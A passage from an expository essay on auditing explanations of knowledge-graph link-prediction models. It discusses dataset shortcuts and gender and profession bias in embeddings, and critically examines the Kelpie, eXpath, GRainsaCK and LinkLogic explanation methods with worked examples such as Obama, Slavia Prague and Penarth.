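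Homophily can also change over time. Cowen, Stark and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends of Friends* that students' friendships became less homophilous on demographic traits as the students got to know their cohort better. They didn't study occupation, but their result is a reason not to assume that a rate measured among new acquaintances also holds among old friends.

The larger problem is that the friendships in a knowledge graph are not a fair sample of friendships. People tend to write down what seems noteworthy, so a graph is more likely to record that a president knows a supermodel than that he knows his neighbour. The data on professions is skewed too. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, cites a finding that "researcher" was the most frequent occupation in the data, although only about 2% of people in the United States are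 researchers.

A useful outside check would therefore compare Mandela with people like him. Heads of state meet many celebrities whatever their own profession was, so friendship with an actor is probably weaker evidence about a president than about a waiter in Los Angeles. An auditor could sample politicians from a source other than the training data, look up their friends, and count again. If no such source exists, the auditor can report only that the premise holds in the dataset, not whether it holds elsewhere.

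### When the model needs no reason

Sometimes one answer is so common in the data that a model can do well without any evidence about the case in front of it. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings*, found an extreme example in FB15k-237. Of the facts about the currency of a film's budget, 1,164 of 1,210 in the training set and 146 of 151 in the test set give the US dollar. The models got the currency right whenever it was the dollar and never otherwise.

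Suppose such a model explained its answer by saying that the film's director was American. A count would confirm the sensible premise that films by American directors nearly always have dollar budgets, but nearly all the other films do too. With a base rate of 96%, even a perfect reason could raise accuracy by only four points, and the models evidently had no way of recognising the exceptions.

Rossi and colleagues define three biases of this sort, each with a threshold that an auditor can check by counting:

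- **Type 1, a dominant answer.** More than 75% of the training facts with a given relation have the same object. If the vast majority of people with a listed gender are men, then "male" is an easy guess for Barack Obama.
- **Type 2, a default answer.** Some relations allow several answers for the same subject. This bias is present if more than 50% of the subjects have one particular answer among theirs. If most people in the data speak English besides other languages, then "English" is an easy guess for Cristiano Ronaldo.
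- **Type 3, a stand-in relation.** When one relation links two entities, another relation also links them more than 50% of the time, and the training data already contain the first link for the pair in question. In FB15k, an older version of the benchmark, the creator of a television programme is almost always its producer too.

They then removed the test facts prone to any of these biases and recalculated the results without retraining the models. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of predictions in which the model ranked the correct answer first.

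| Model | FB15k-237, all facts | FB15k-237, without bias-prone facts | YAGO3-10, all facts | YAGO3-10, without bias-prone facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.272 | 0.205 | 0.501 | 0.186 |
| AnyBURL | 0.269 | 0.201 | 0.492 | 0.169 |

The removed facts made up 9.8% of the test predictions on FB15k-237 and 54.1% on YAGO3-10, a benchmark drawn from another knowledge graph. These figures imply that ComplEx was right on about 89% of the bias-prone predictions in FB15k-237 and about 21% of the others.

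AnyBURL learns explicit rules that a person can read, rather than embeddings, but its accuracy fell about as much as that of ComplEx. So readable rules do not protect against the problem. "Film budgets are in US dollars" is readable, and a system that printed it would be faithful, but the rule would still fail on every British film with a budget in pounds.

The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that all the lost answers were right for bad reasons. Much of the bias in YAGO3-10 comes from two relations, "affiliated to" and "plays for", that are almost interchangeable in the data because a footballer who plays for a club is also affiliated to it. But "he plays for the club because he is affiliated to it" does little more than restate the prediction. Other relations are correlated in the data but have much less to connect them, as when an explanation gives someone's football club as the reason for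 their birthplace.

Rossi and colleagues also worry that many of the remaining test facts may not be predictable at all, even by a human with the same training data. In that case the lower scores partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. A dataset can also pass the three tests and still be flawed. WN18RR, the graph of word meanings, had none of these biases, but many of its relations are symmetric, so a model that has seen that A is related to B can answer that B is related to A. Removing the test facts that involve such relations lowered ComplEx's score from 0.443 to 0.161.

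### Gender and profession

The unstated premise that researchers have studied most is that a person's gender helps predict their profession. A model can infer a profession from gender while its explanation cites a friend or a school.

In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) first compared the scores that a model trained on Wikidata gave Barack and Michelle Obama for each profession. This method worked poorly because the scores depended too much on particular facts about these two people. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although the data contained 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones.

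They therefore changed one person's embedding at a time and compared it with itself. They moved the embedding *e* slightly in the direction that raises the model's score for "male" and lowers its score for "female":

e′ = e + α × gradient of [score(e, gender, male) − score(e, gender, female)]

Here α is a small number (0.01 in their experiments), and the gradient is the direction in which the difference between the two scores grows fastest. They then calculated how much each profession's score had changed and averaged the change over everyone in the graph. A shift towards "male" raised the scores for banker and engineer, and a shift towards "female" raised those for nurse and homekeeper. Fisher and colleagues note that such embeddings would make a fact-checking system less likely to accept a true claim that a woman is a politician.

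These results mostly follow the counts in the data, but not always. About 4% of the bankers in Wikidata were women, compared with about 1% of the priests, yet the embeddings linked banker with men more strongly than they did priest. The researchers could not say why, because each embedding depends on so many connected facts.

Their other example is less convincing. The graph contained 18 African American and 16 Jewish publishers, but the embeddings associated the profession with being Jewish. Fisher and colleagues conclude that a simple count would have missed this. But the graph seems to label far more people as African American than as Jewish (1,123 against 50 among television actors, for instance), so publishers were probably a larger share of the Jewish group. Comparing rates instead of raw counts might well have found the pattern.

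In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) searched for premises that nobody had suspected. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from embeddings. For each profession, they took the absolute difference between the shares of two groups for whom the classifier predicted it, then added up these differences. On FB15k-237, nationality scored between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the embedding method, and gender between 0.13 and 0.19. On a large part of Wikidata, given name scored between 0.51 and 0.63. They suggest that one may want to remove the link between given names and professions, because a name should not normally affect someone's occupation.

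But the highest score, above 1.1, was for the position someone plays in a team. This correlation is harmless, since anyone who plays as a goalkeeper is an athlete. So you can't tell from the size of a correlation whether it is a proper basis for a prediction.

Language models may widen the differences. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023) compares models that learn only from the graph with models that also use a language model to read a short description of each person. It measures recall, the share of people with an occupation whom the model correctly assigns to it. The gap in recall between men and women was at most 0.04 for the graph-only models but reached 0.12 for those with a language model, which recognised women's occupations better than men's.

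This is weak evidence that graph-only models are fairer. They predicted occupations correctly only about 4% of the time, and a model that is nearly always wrong can show little difference between groups. The comparison also used only 1,020 facts, 85% of them about men, and the test set contained only one female footballer.

The most recent and broadest of these measurements comes from *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* by Das and Soni (2025), who built separate graphs for 21 countries and regions. They hid the occupations of half the people in each occupation, learned embeddings from the rest, and trained a classifier to recover the hidden ones. If it recognised an occupation more reliably among men, they called the occupation male-biased. On average the differences were small. With TransE embeddings, for example, the classifier recognised 90% of men's occupations and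 86% of women's.

The averages concealed opposite biases in different regions. Businessperson, diplomat and songwriter were among the occupations with a male bias in the Global North and a female bias in the Global South, while basketball player and swimmer showed the reverse. Das and Soni suggest that this reflects the jobs men and women tend to do in these regions. Their measure doesn't support that, because it captures how well a classifier recognises an occupation, not how many men or women have it. Individual entries may also be unreliable, since an occupation needed only two men and two women to qualify. Still, the reversals are a good reason to repeat the counts for the country where people will use a model, even if the premise held up in the full dataset.

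### Is a correlation a bad reason?

One could object that this procedure discounts correlations too heavily, since they are ordinary evidence. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes rightly considers lung disease more likely, without first proving that smoking caused this patient's cough. In the first dataset above, someone who ignored the friendship would make worse guesses about who is an actor. Link prediction could hardly exist without such patterns, and if Rossi and colleagues are right that many facts are unpredictable once the easy patterns are gone, the graph may often contain no better evidence.

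An explanation can rest on a correlation and still be good, but the correlation has to meet some conditions before a reader should accept it as a reason.

An explanation can state the premise it relies on. With the invented figures from above, the Mandela argument could read: "Mandela had a friend who is an actor, and 60% of people in this dataset with an actor friend are actors, compared with 20% of everyone." The argument is still weak, but readers can now see that and reply that Mandela had many friends and that the graph mostly covers celebrities. The doctor doesn't need to state the premise because most people already know that smoking damages the lungs.

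The pattern also has to hold where people use the model. The doctor relies on studies of many populations, while the pattern about actors may come from one volunteer-built database. If the share of actors falls from 20% to 1%, the same friendship supports a probability of 5.7% instead of 60%, even though the wording of the explanation stays the same.

Finally, it has to be acceptable to apply the correlation to a person, and data can't settle whether it is. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph in which all US presidents are men. The graph is accurate, but a model that infers from it that a woman can't become president is wrong about the law and unfair to women. What is acceptable also depends on the use. Keidar and colleagues would remove the influence of gender from a system that answers questions about historical figures, but keep it in medical data, where it can help with diagnosis.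 Likewise, few people would mind if a film website guessed someone's profession from their friends, but a loan applicant would have good grounds to complain if a bank refused them because their friends had failed to repay loans, even if the correlation were just as strong.

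## Step two: remove the cited facts, or give them to someone else

To find out whether the model used the cited facts, an auditor has to change them and see whether the prediction changes too. A count can only confirm the correlation, in this case that friends in the data often share a profession. For the Mandela argument, the auditor could delete the friendship with Campbell, or make Campbell a friend of fifty other politicians and count how many of them R2D2 now classifies as actors.

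Removing facts is harder with an embedding model. R2D2 follows facts through the graph when it makes a decision, but an embedding model receives only the lists of numbers for a subject, a relation and an object. The facts shaped those numbers during training, so the auditor has to change the training data and retrain the model. Retraining for every fact that might matter would take far too long on a large graph. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) presents Kelpie, a program that approximates the retraining well enough to search for the facts behind a prediction.

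### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Kelpie produces two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts whose removal changes the model's top answer. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts that produces the same answer when given to other entities. Both contain only facts that mention the entity the question is about.

Suppose a model predicts that Barack Obama's nationality is USA. Removing the fact that Obama was president of the USA probably won't change the answer, because the graph also records that he belonged to the 109th US Congress. The necessary explanation must include both facts, and any others that would preserve the prediction. The sufficient explanation can be shorter. If adding "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping's facts makes the model predict that Xi is American, and the same happens with other people, that one fact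 is enough.

The word "necessary" is a little misleading here. If the set is the smallest, putting any one of its facts back restores the prediction, so the prediction requires only that at least one of them be present.

### How Kelpie searches

**The pre-filter** keeps the 20 most promising facts about the entity, based on the number of steps in the graph between the other entity in each fact and the predicted answer. "Obama was president of the USA" has a distance of 0 because it mentions the USA itself. "Obama was born in Honolulu" has a distance of 1. "Bill Gates supported Obama" has a distance of 2 because Gates was born in Seattle, and Seattle is in the USA.

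This saves time, but it can hide shortcuts. Rossi and colleagues say that an explanation such as "Obama is left-handed" would reveal a spurious correlation. But "left-handed" connects to the USA only through other left-handed people, so if Obama has many facts closer to the USA, the filter may discard this one before Kelpie tests it. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024), in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering*, also criticise the filter for discarding facts that could be part of a valid explanation. Their extension, Kelpie++, can favour paths through entities of similar types, so Honolulu counts as closer to the United States than the Obamacare law. This may produce more sensible explanations, but it could make senseless shortcuts even easier to miss. An auditor who suspects a particular fact should test it directly.

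**The relevance engine** estimates what the model would predict if it had never seen certain facts. It adds two copies of Obama to the trained model, one with all of his facts and one without the facts under test. Each copy starts with a random embedding, and the engine trains only these two embeddings. If "USA" ranks 1st for the full copy and 9th for the reduced copy, the facts have a relevance of 8. Comparing the reduced copy with the full copy, rather than with the original Obama, cancels some of the random variation from training a new embedding.

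For a sufficient explanation, the engine makes copies of other entities, with and without the added facts, and calculates for each

(rank before − rank after) ÷ (rank before − 1)

It then averages the results. If "USA" moves from 41st to 5th place for Xi Jinping, the value is 36 ÷ 40 = 0.9.

The approximation leaves out indirect effects. Fully retraining the model without a friendship would also change the friend's embedding, and through it other people's embeddings. Recent work still relies on such approximations. *Hakken* (2026), on predicting future discoveries, scores explanations by estimating how adding or removing facts would change the model's output.

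**The explanation builder** tests single facts first, then sets of two, three and four. Twenty facts can form 6,195 sets of these sizes, so within each size it starts with the sets whose facts had the highest average relevance when tested alone. It stops when a set passes a threshold, which Rossi and colleagues put at 5 lost places for necessary explanations and 0.9 for sufficient ones. As the sets it tests become less relevant, it becomes more likely to move on to the next size. The search usually takes a few dozen or a few hundred tests. KernelSHAP, a general method for measuring how much each input contributes to an output, needed hundreds of thousands.

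If no set passes, Kelpie returns the best one it found, so an explanation may have failed Kelpie's own test. If several sets of the same size would pass, it returns whichever it finds first. A user who sees three facts therefore can't assume that the other facts are irrelevant.

### What happened after full retraining

Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie on three embedding models and five datasets. For each combination, they picked 100 test predictions that the model had got right and extracted a necessary explanation for each. They then deleted all the facts in these explanations from the training data and retrained the model. Top-1 accuracy on these predictions started at 1, so any fall shows that the deleted facts mattered.

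To test sufficient explanations, they picked ten random entities per prediction for which the model had not given the same answer, so accuracy started at 0. They added the facts to these entities, retrained the model, and counted how many of the 1,000 new predictions matched the original answer. The table gives the results for ComplEx.

| Dataset | Change after removal | Facts per necessary explanation | Change after transfer | Facts per sufficient explanation |
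|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | −0.590 | 3.83 | +0.377 | 2.51 |
| YAGO3-10 | −0.960 | 2.27 | +0.858 | 1.04 |

On YAGO3-10, removing two or three facts was enough to change 96 of the 100 answers, and adding one fact usually gave another entity the same answer. On FB15k-237, 41 answers did not change after the removal. The average of 3.83 facts is also close to the maximum of four, so Kelpie had often searched up to its limit.

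Some of the changes could come from retraining itself, since a model trained twice on the same data can rank answers differently. This effect seems small for ComplEx. Removing the facts chosen by CRIAGE, an older method that picks one fact by a mathematical approximation, changed only 9% of the answers on FB15k-237 and 5% on YAGO3-10. A better control would remove the same number of randomly chosen facts about the same entities.

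To check that the explanations contained no unneeded facts, Rossi and colleagues dropped a random part of each one and repeated the test. The necessary explanations for ComplEx lost 39% of their effect on FB15k-237 and 61.5% on YAGO3-10. The sufficient explanations on YAGO3-10 lost 99.3%, but this figure means little because nearly all of them contained a single fact, and the researchers treated dropping part of a one-fact explanation as dropping all of it.

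### Birthplaces and football clubs

Rossi and colleagues also looked at individual explanations in YAGO3-10 and found a series of correct birthplace predictions, all explained by the person's football club. The model predicted that Otto Hemele was born in Prague because he was affiliated with the club Slavia Prague, and that Pablo Menéndez was born in Montevideo because he played for Club Nacional. These are sufficient explanations, and they pass the test because giving the club to other entities changes their predicted birthplace to the same city.

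So the explanations are faithful, and they are plausible because many players start out at a local club. But a professional footballer can play for clubs in several countries, so a club is poor evidence of a birthplace. Rossi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the dataset. YAGO3-10 contains few personal details and many facts about football, so players' slight preference for clubs from their birthplace may be the model's best available clue.

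Even a slight preference can determine the top answer. Suppose 12% of a club's players were born in the club's city, and no other city accounts for more than 3%. A model with no better evidence will rank the club's city first for every player, and will be wrong 88% of the time. The published examples can't show this, because the researchers explained only correct predictions. Someone who judges the model by those examples will think clubs predict birthplaces much better than they do. An auditor should also extract explanations for wrong predictions and check how often the same reason led to a wrong answer.

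One of the examples doesn't fit the obvious premise that players are born in their club's city. The model predicted that Ljubiša Spajić was born in Belgrade, and the explanation is that he played for Budućnost Podgorica, but Podgorica is the capital of Montenegro. Perhaps many of the club's players in the data come from Belgrade, or perhaps the model treats all clubs from the former Yugoslavia alike. The transfer test shows that the club matters but not why, so the auditor still has to write down the possible premises and count.

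Who receives the fact also matters. Kelpie chooses the other entities at random, and many of them may have no facts that point to any birthplace. A harder test would be to add Slavia Prague to the record of someone who went to school in Lisbon and started out at a Lisbon club. If the model then predicts "Prague", it is weighting the club above better evidence, which is a more serious fault than using the club when there is no other evidence.

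### Film casts

In another set of examples from YAGO3-10, the pattern has a better basis. The models correctly predicted that Billy Halop acted in *Hell's Kitchen*, and Kelpie's explanation was that he acted in *Crime School*, *On Dress Parade* and *The Angels Wash Their Faces*. Halop belonged to the Dead End Kids, a group of actors who made many films together. Kelpie explained a prediction about Moe Howard of the Three Stooges in the same way, by listing four of his other films. (A column heading in the paper calls these explanations sufficient, but the text and the caption call them necessary.)

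The dataset contains no mention of these groups. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the models identified them from the films their members had in common. If so, the models learned a real pattern. The Dead End Kids worked as a group, so Halop's earlier films with them are good evidence that he was in the next one.

Yet the explanation about Halop is less clear to most readers than the one about Slavia Prague. Someone who doesn't know these films sees only four titles. The explanation omits the premise that the same actors keep appearing in them, and Kelpie can't supply it because the casts are recorded in facts about other people.

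The removal test also doesn't prove that the model recognised a group. It might have learned that Halop appears in crime films from the late 1930s, whoever else is in them. To check, one could keep Halop's films but remove his colleagues from them. If the prediction depends on the group, it should then fail.

### When removing a fact changes nothing

A fact may be relevant even if the prediction stays the same without it, because the model may have had other facts that were just as good. In YAGO3-10, for example, several facts place the Welsh town of Penarth in Wales.

 

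The older methods explained this prediction by the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but removing that fact and retraining did not change the prediction. Kelpie's explanation also included the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and removing all three facts changed the prediction. Each fact would have seemed irrelevant in a test that removed only one at a time.

Redundant facts can also mislead Kelpie's own search. Kelpie tries sets of facts in order of how much their facts matter individually, so three facts that fully compensate for one another's removal would start at the bottom of the list.

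A method can also make the opposite mistake and cite a fact that has no effect on the prediction. For the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt was Indian, the older methods gave the fact that he was married as a sufficient explanation. Giving this fact to other people did not make the model predict that they were Indian. Kelpie cited that Dutt had lived in Kolkata, believed in Hinduism, and was ethnically Indian and Bengali. Giving other people these facts together did change the predictions.

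Some facts are redundant because the graph records them in more than one way. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) examined the prediction that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. Kelpie's best single fact was that this film is the sequel to the second one. Removing it had no effect, because the graph also contained the reverse fact, that the second film is the prequel to the third. Before testing a fact, an auditor should look for its reverse and for relations that mean nearly the same, and remove these along with it.

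Their method, eXpath, selects facts that fit rules found in the data, and it prints each rule with its confidence, the share of cases in which the rule is right. For the prediction that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan, one rule is that films in Japanese come from Japan, with a confidence of 0.669. The rule is the premise that Kelpie's explanations leave out, and the confidence measures its strength.

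However, the model doesn't necessarily use a strong rule. KGEAttack, another rule-based method, explained the same prediction by the fact that *Porco Rosso* is an anime film. The rule behind this explanation has a confidence of 0.846, but removing the fact had no effect on the prediction. Removing the film's language lowered the prediction's reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) by 73%. The model may not have used the genre, or other facts may have made up for its removal.

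eXpath also combines the confidences of all the rules that support a fact:

score = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)…

Here c is a rule's confidence and w is the importance of the fact within the rule, which is at most 1. The four rules listed for *Porco Rosso* give a combined confidence of at most 0.84, although the paper puts it above 0.9. Even 0.84 is too high, because the formula treats the rules as independent and all four start from the film's language.

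A prediction can also survive because it never depended on the entity's own facts, as when a model answers "US dollar" for every film budget. Rossi and colleagues suggest that every method did worse on FB15k-237 because of such biases, which make some answers easy to guess. Judging by the accuracy figures in the earlier study of dataset biases, about a third of ComplEx's correct predictions on that dataset were prone to them. These biases could explain many of the 41 answers that survived, and redundant facts could explain others.

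The share was even higher on YAGO3-10, at about 83%, yet removal worked very well there, probably because the bias is of a different kind. When relations are nearly interchangeable, such as "plays for" and "affiliated to", the prediction does depend on a fact about the person, and Kelpie can remove that fact.

Combining removal and transfer helps to tell these cases apart.

| Removing the facts | Giving them to others | Likely reading |
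|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Produces the same answer | The model relies on the facts, and the pattern extends to other entities |
| Changes the answer | Has little effect | The facts work only together with others about this entity |
| Has no effect | Produces the same answer | Other facts about the entity are enough without them |
| Has no effect | Has little effect | The facts are irrelevant, or too weak to matter alone |

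A base-rate prediction can look like any irrelevant fact in the last row. An auditor can check for this by asking the model the same question about a stand-in with only a few unrelated facts. If the model still answers "US dollar", no fact about the film explains the prediction, and the accurate explanation is that most films in the data have dollar budgets.

Redundancy remains a problem in newer systems that give a model a knowledge graph as background for generating scientific hypotheses. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a small set of highly ranked facts can often reproduce the output of the full graph, but that random sets can too if they are large enough. A set of facts can therefore be enough to reproduce the output even when other sets would work as well.

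### Comparing explanation methods

Rossi and colleagues report that Kelpie nearly always outperformed the older methods, but Kelpie could remove up to four facts, while the older methods could remove only one. When they limited Kelpie to a single fact, its effect for ComplEx on FB15k-237 shrank from −0.590 to −0.440. The best older method, Data Poisoning, reached −0.340 there, and it did better than single-fact Kelpie on some other datasets.

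*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation should be short and have a large effect, and that comparisons should consider both. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose removing one fact moves the right answer from 1st to 16th place, and removing two facts moves it to 31st. Neither explanation is better, because the second has a larger effect but uses an extra fact.

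They retested five methods with ComplEx on FB15k-237, using 50 predictions that the model had ranked first.

| Method | Facts per explanation | Average places lost | Top-1 accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

When each removes one fact, Kelpie and Data Poisoning have nearly the same effect. The full version of Kelpie has twice the effect, but it removes almost four times as many facts.

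Kelpie's removals changed only 28% of the answers here, compared with 59% in the original study. The choice of predictions alone can't explain so large a gap. Lonardi and colleagues had also trained ComplEx with different settings, because under the original ones the model's error on held-out data rose during training. Perhaps a model that fits its training data too closely depends more on individual facts. The result applies only to one trained model, so an auditor should test the version that people use.

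The effects were also small. If 14 of the 50 answers lost first place, they fell by about two places on average. Kelpie looks for sets of facts whose removal is expected to lower an answer by at least five places, so either its search often failed to find one or its stand-ins exaggerate the effect of removing facts. A change in the top answer can mean that two answers were nearly tied, so an auditor should also report the new rank.

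Averages can hide such details. Lonardi and colleagues note that most of CRIAGE's average loss came from a single prediction. They also show that the mean reciprocal rank, a common measure, gives extra weight to changes near the top. If two answers both start in 2nd place, moving both to 3rd lowers the measure more than moving one to 4th, although each change loses two places in total.

Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving eXpath and Kelpie the same maximum number of facts and averaging five training runs. Across three models and four datasets, removing one fact chosen by eXpath reduced top-1 accuracy by 61%, and removing up to four reduced it by 79%. The reductions for Kelpie were 50% and 69%. Part of eXpath's advantage may come from having more facts to choose from, since it can also remove facts about the predicted answer. In the Pryce example, the film had 96 facts and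 Pryce only 32, so each of Pryce's facts was harder to replace.

The length of an explanation can be counted in groups or in facts. Kelpie++ can group similar facts and remove them together. Kelpie explained the prediction that Gabourey Sidibe is American by citing two films and a television series, while Kelpie++ cited two groups, "movies" and "TV series", containing seven titles in total. A reader may find two groups as easy to understand as two facts, but the test removes seven facts, so a comparison of effects should count all seven.

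Lonardi and colleagues also question the transfer test because ten entities are less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237, so success with them may not extend to the rest. The test also leaves out part of the argument. Suppose a model infers that Paris is in Europe because Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Only the first fact mentions Paris, so only that fact can appear in a sufficient explanation of this kind. Anyone who doesn't know where Île-de-France is will learn nothing from it. Kelpie's explanations can therefore have the same gap as the Campbell argument, even when they pass every retraining test.

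*GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) presents software that trains the models, runs CRIAGE, Data Poisoning, Kelpie and Kelpie++, and scores all their explanations in the same way. The software also includes methods that pick facts at random, a control the original Kelpie test lacked. Barile and colleagues had not yet released any benchmark results.

Instead of retraining the model, GRainsaCK prompts a language model to guess the prediction with and without the explanation. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. This measures whether the explanation is informative to the language model, not whether it is faithful. If the language model learned where Penarth is during training, it would guess "Wales" without help, so Kelpie's three facts would score 0. "Slavia Prague" could score 1 just because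 the club's name includes the city's.

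## Step three: find out what the hidden representations carry

Removing the friendship with Campbell can show that it affected a model's prediction, but not what the model had learned about Campbell. That information is in Campbell's embedding, and an explanation made of facts leaves it out. An auditor can guess the missing premise and test the guess against the data, as in step one, or look for the premise in the embeddings.

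### Adding noise to the embeddings

Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, explain a prediction by disturbing it slightly, many times over. Take the prediction that the entertainer George Jessel was an actor. Their program, LinkLogic, makes 1,000 copies of the embeddings for "George Jessel" and "actor" and adds random noise to each copy:

ĥ = h + α × noise(σₕ)

t̂ = t + α × noise(σₜ)

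Here h and t are the embeddings of the subject and the object. The values σₕ and σₜ set the spread of the noise according to the distance to the embeddings of similar entities, and α scales it (α was 1 in the experiments). The model then scores the prediction again for every copy.

LinkLogic also scores short paths that start or end at Jessel or "actor", such as "Jessel was married to Lois Andrews". The score of a path with *l* steps is

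S = (1/l) × Σ −log(1 − f)

where f is the plausibility, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to each step. The logarithm spreads out the values near 1, so raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 adds as much to S as raising it from 0.95 to 0.975.

The last step is a regression that looks for the paths whose scores move with the prediction's score:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ, with every βⱼ ≥ 0

In this formula, yᵢ is the score of the prediction in copy i, on the same logarithmic scale, xᵢⱼ is the score of path j in that copy, and βⱼ is the path's weight. The term with λ (0.2 in the experiments) adds a penalty for every weight, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. LinkLogic prints the paths with positive weights, highest first. The method takes less than ten seconds per prediction and needs no retraining.

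The method can pick up hidden context because of how the model calculates its scores. In ComplEx, the embedding model used here, Jessel's raw score for a fact depends on how far his embedding points in a direction determined by the fact's relation and other entity. If "married to Andrews" and "is an actor" have similar directions, noise will raise or lower their scores together. The directions could be similar because Andrews's embedding reflects acting, for example.

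But the model doesn't use the score for the marriage to calculate the score for "actor", so a positive weight means only that the two scores tend to rise and fall together. To find out whether the prediction depends on the marriage, the auditor still has to remove the marriage from the training data and retrain the model.

The rule that weights can't be negative makes the explanations easier to read but hides evidence against a prediction. For example, if being a lawyer lowered someone's score for "actor", LinkLogic's explanation could not show it.

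### An actor, a mathematician and an engineer

Kumar-Singh and colleagues print explanations for randomly chosen facts from FB13, a part of Freebase with 13 relations. Three of the explanations for professions each consist of a single fact.

| Prediction | Cited fact | Weight | Premise that would make it a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Jessel was an actor | His spouse was Lois Andrews | 0.133 | Andrews was an actor, and spouses in the data often share a profession |
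| Pavel Alexandrov was a mathematician | His institution was Moscow State University | 0.328 | Many people whom the data link to this university are mathematicians |
| Cyril Gordon Martin was an engineer | He died in Woolwich | 0.253 | Engineers are unusually common among people in the data who died in Woolwich |

The explanation for Jessel makes the same argument as the one for Campbell, but with a spouse instead of a friend. LinkLogic also considers two-step paths between the two entities in a prediction, so it could have printed "Jessel was married to Andrews, and Andrews was an actor". Either this path was not shortlisted or the regression gave it no weight.

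The explanation for Alexandrov is the easiest to accept because mathematicians work at universities. Chemists and historians do too, so the same fact would equally support predicting "chemist" or "historian". It is a reason to guess "mathematician" only if mathematicians make up a large share of the people linked to that university in the data, which the auditor can count.

Dying in Woolwich seems an absurd reason for being an engineer, but a career in army engineering could explain both, because Woolwich had a military academy that trained engineers for the British Army. A reader who knows this may trust the explanation too much, since the dataset might contain only three people who died in Woolwich.

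The weights are regression coefficients, not probabilities. If the plausibility of Jessel's marriage rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the other path scores stay the same, the weight of 0.133 means the regression predicts that the plausibility of "actor" will rise from 0.90 to about 0.909. It doesn't mean that 13.3% of people married to actors are actors, or that the marriage makes him 13.3% more likely to be one. Weights can also exceed 1. In LinkLogic's explanation of Moses's marriage to Zipporah, Zipporah's marriage to Moses has a weight of 1.341.

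The weights 0.328 and 0.133 also don't show that the university is better evidence than the marriage, because the amount of noise differs between predictions and the same noise changes some path scores more than others. The weights are useful only for ranking facts within one explanation, and even there a high rank doesn't make a fact a sensible reason. For the prediction that Jeff Porcaro was a session musician, LinkLogic gave 0.347 to his being a drummer, 0.164 to a link with Hartford, Connecticut, and only 0.122 to his being a record producer.

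### How little the regression explains

Kumar-Singh and colleagues measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the prediction's score that the regression accounts for in copies it was not fitted to. They tested 100 true facts for each of the 13 relations, and the mean R² was 0.29. On average, the regression could not relate the other 71% of the variation to the paths in the explanation. At an R² of 0.29, the typical error is only 16% smaller than it would be from guessing the average score every time (√0.71 ≈ 0.84).

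They describe this fidelity as consistently high, which is hard to reconcile with the mean. Some explanations had much higher fidelity, such as one for a fact about the Mozart family with an R² of 0.703. But family relations had the highest fidelity, so fidelity for professions is probably below 0.29.

Part of the shortfall is harmless, because LinkLogic adds noise to "actor" as well as to Jessel, and a fact about Jessel's marriage can't account for the changes caused by the noise in "actor". The rest may reflect information in the embeddings that no path on the shortlist expresses. An auditor who uses LinkLogic should report R² next to each explanation, because a single neat reason looks the same whether R² is 0.7 or 0.05.

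For false facts, R² averaged 0.01, and LinkLogic usually gave no reason. This offers limited reassurance because the model had already rejected most of these facts, with an average plausibility of 0.03. An auditor is more likely to need explanations for false facts that a model accepts, and the experiment did not test those separately.

### Parents, children and "spouses"

Kumar-Singh and colleagues built a benchmark of 6,260 parent-child facts to check the explanations against known good reasons. One fact is that Leopold Mozart was a parent of Maria Mozart. The path "Maria's sibling Wolfgang has the parent Leopold" gets full credit, because they defined siblings as people who share both parents. The path "Maria's parent Anna was married to Leopold" gets half credit, because Leopold could have been a stepfather. LinkLogic's top path scored about 40% better than the top path from a simple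 method that ranks paths by plausibility.

However, this benchmark gives higher scores to explanations that agree with common sense, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model recognised parents by the town they lived in, an explanation that reported this would be faithful but score zero.

In a more convincing check, the researchers offered LinkLogic a path that ought to matter, the reverse fact that Leopold had the child Maria. Across 895 predictions about families with two children, the reverse fact ranked first 95% of the time. Its mean weight was 0.93, compared with 0.38 for the second-ranked fact.

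They then withheld the reverse fact from the list of paths LinkLogic could choose from, and the explanations changed. For Maria Mozart, the path through Anna now came first, with a weight of 0.550. The model, its embeddings and the prediction were the same as before. A reader who saw only the new explanation would think the model had inferred Maria's father from Anna's marriage, although it may simply have stored the reverse fact. An auditor therefore needs to know which paths a method could cite.

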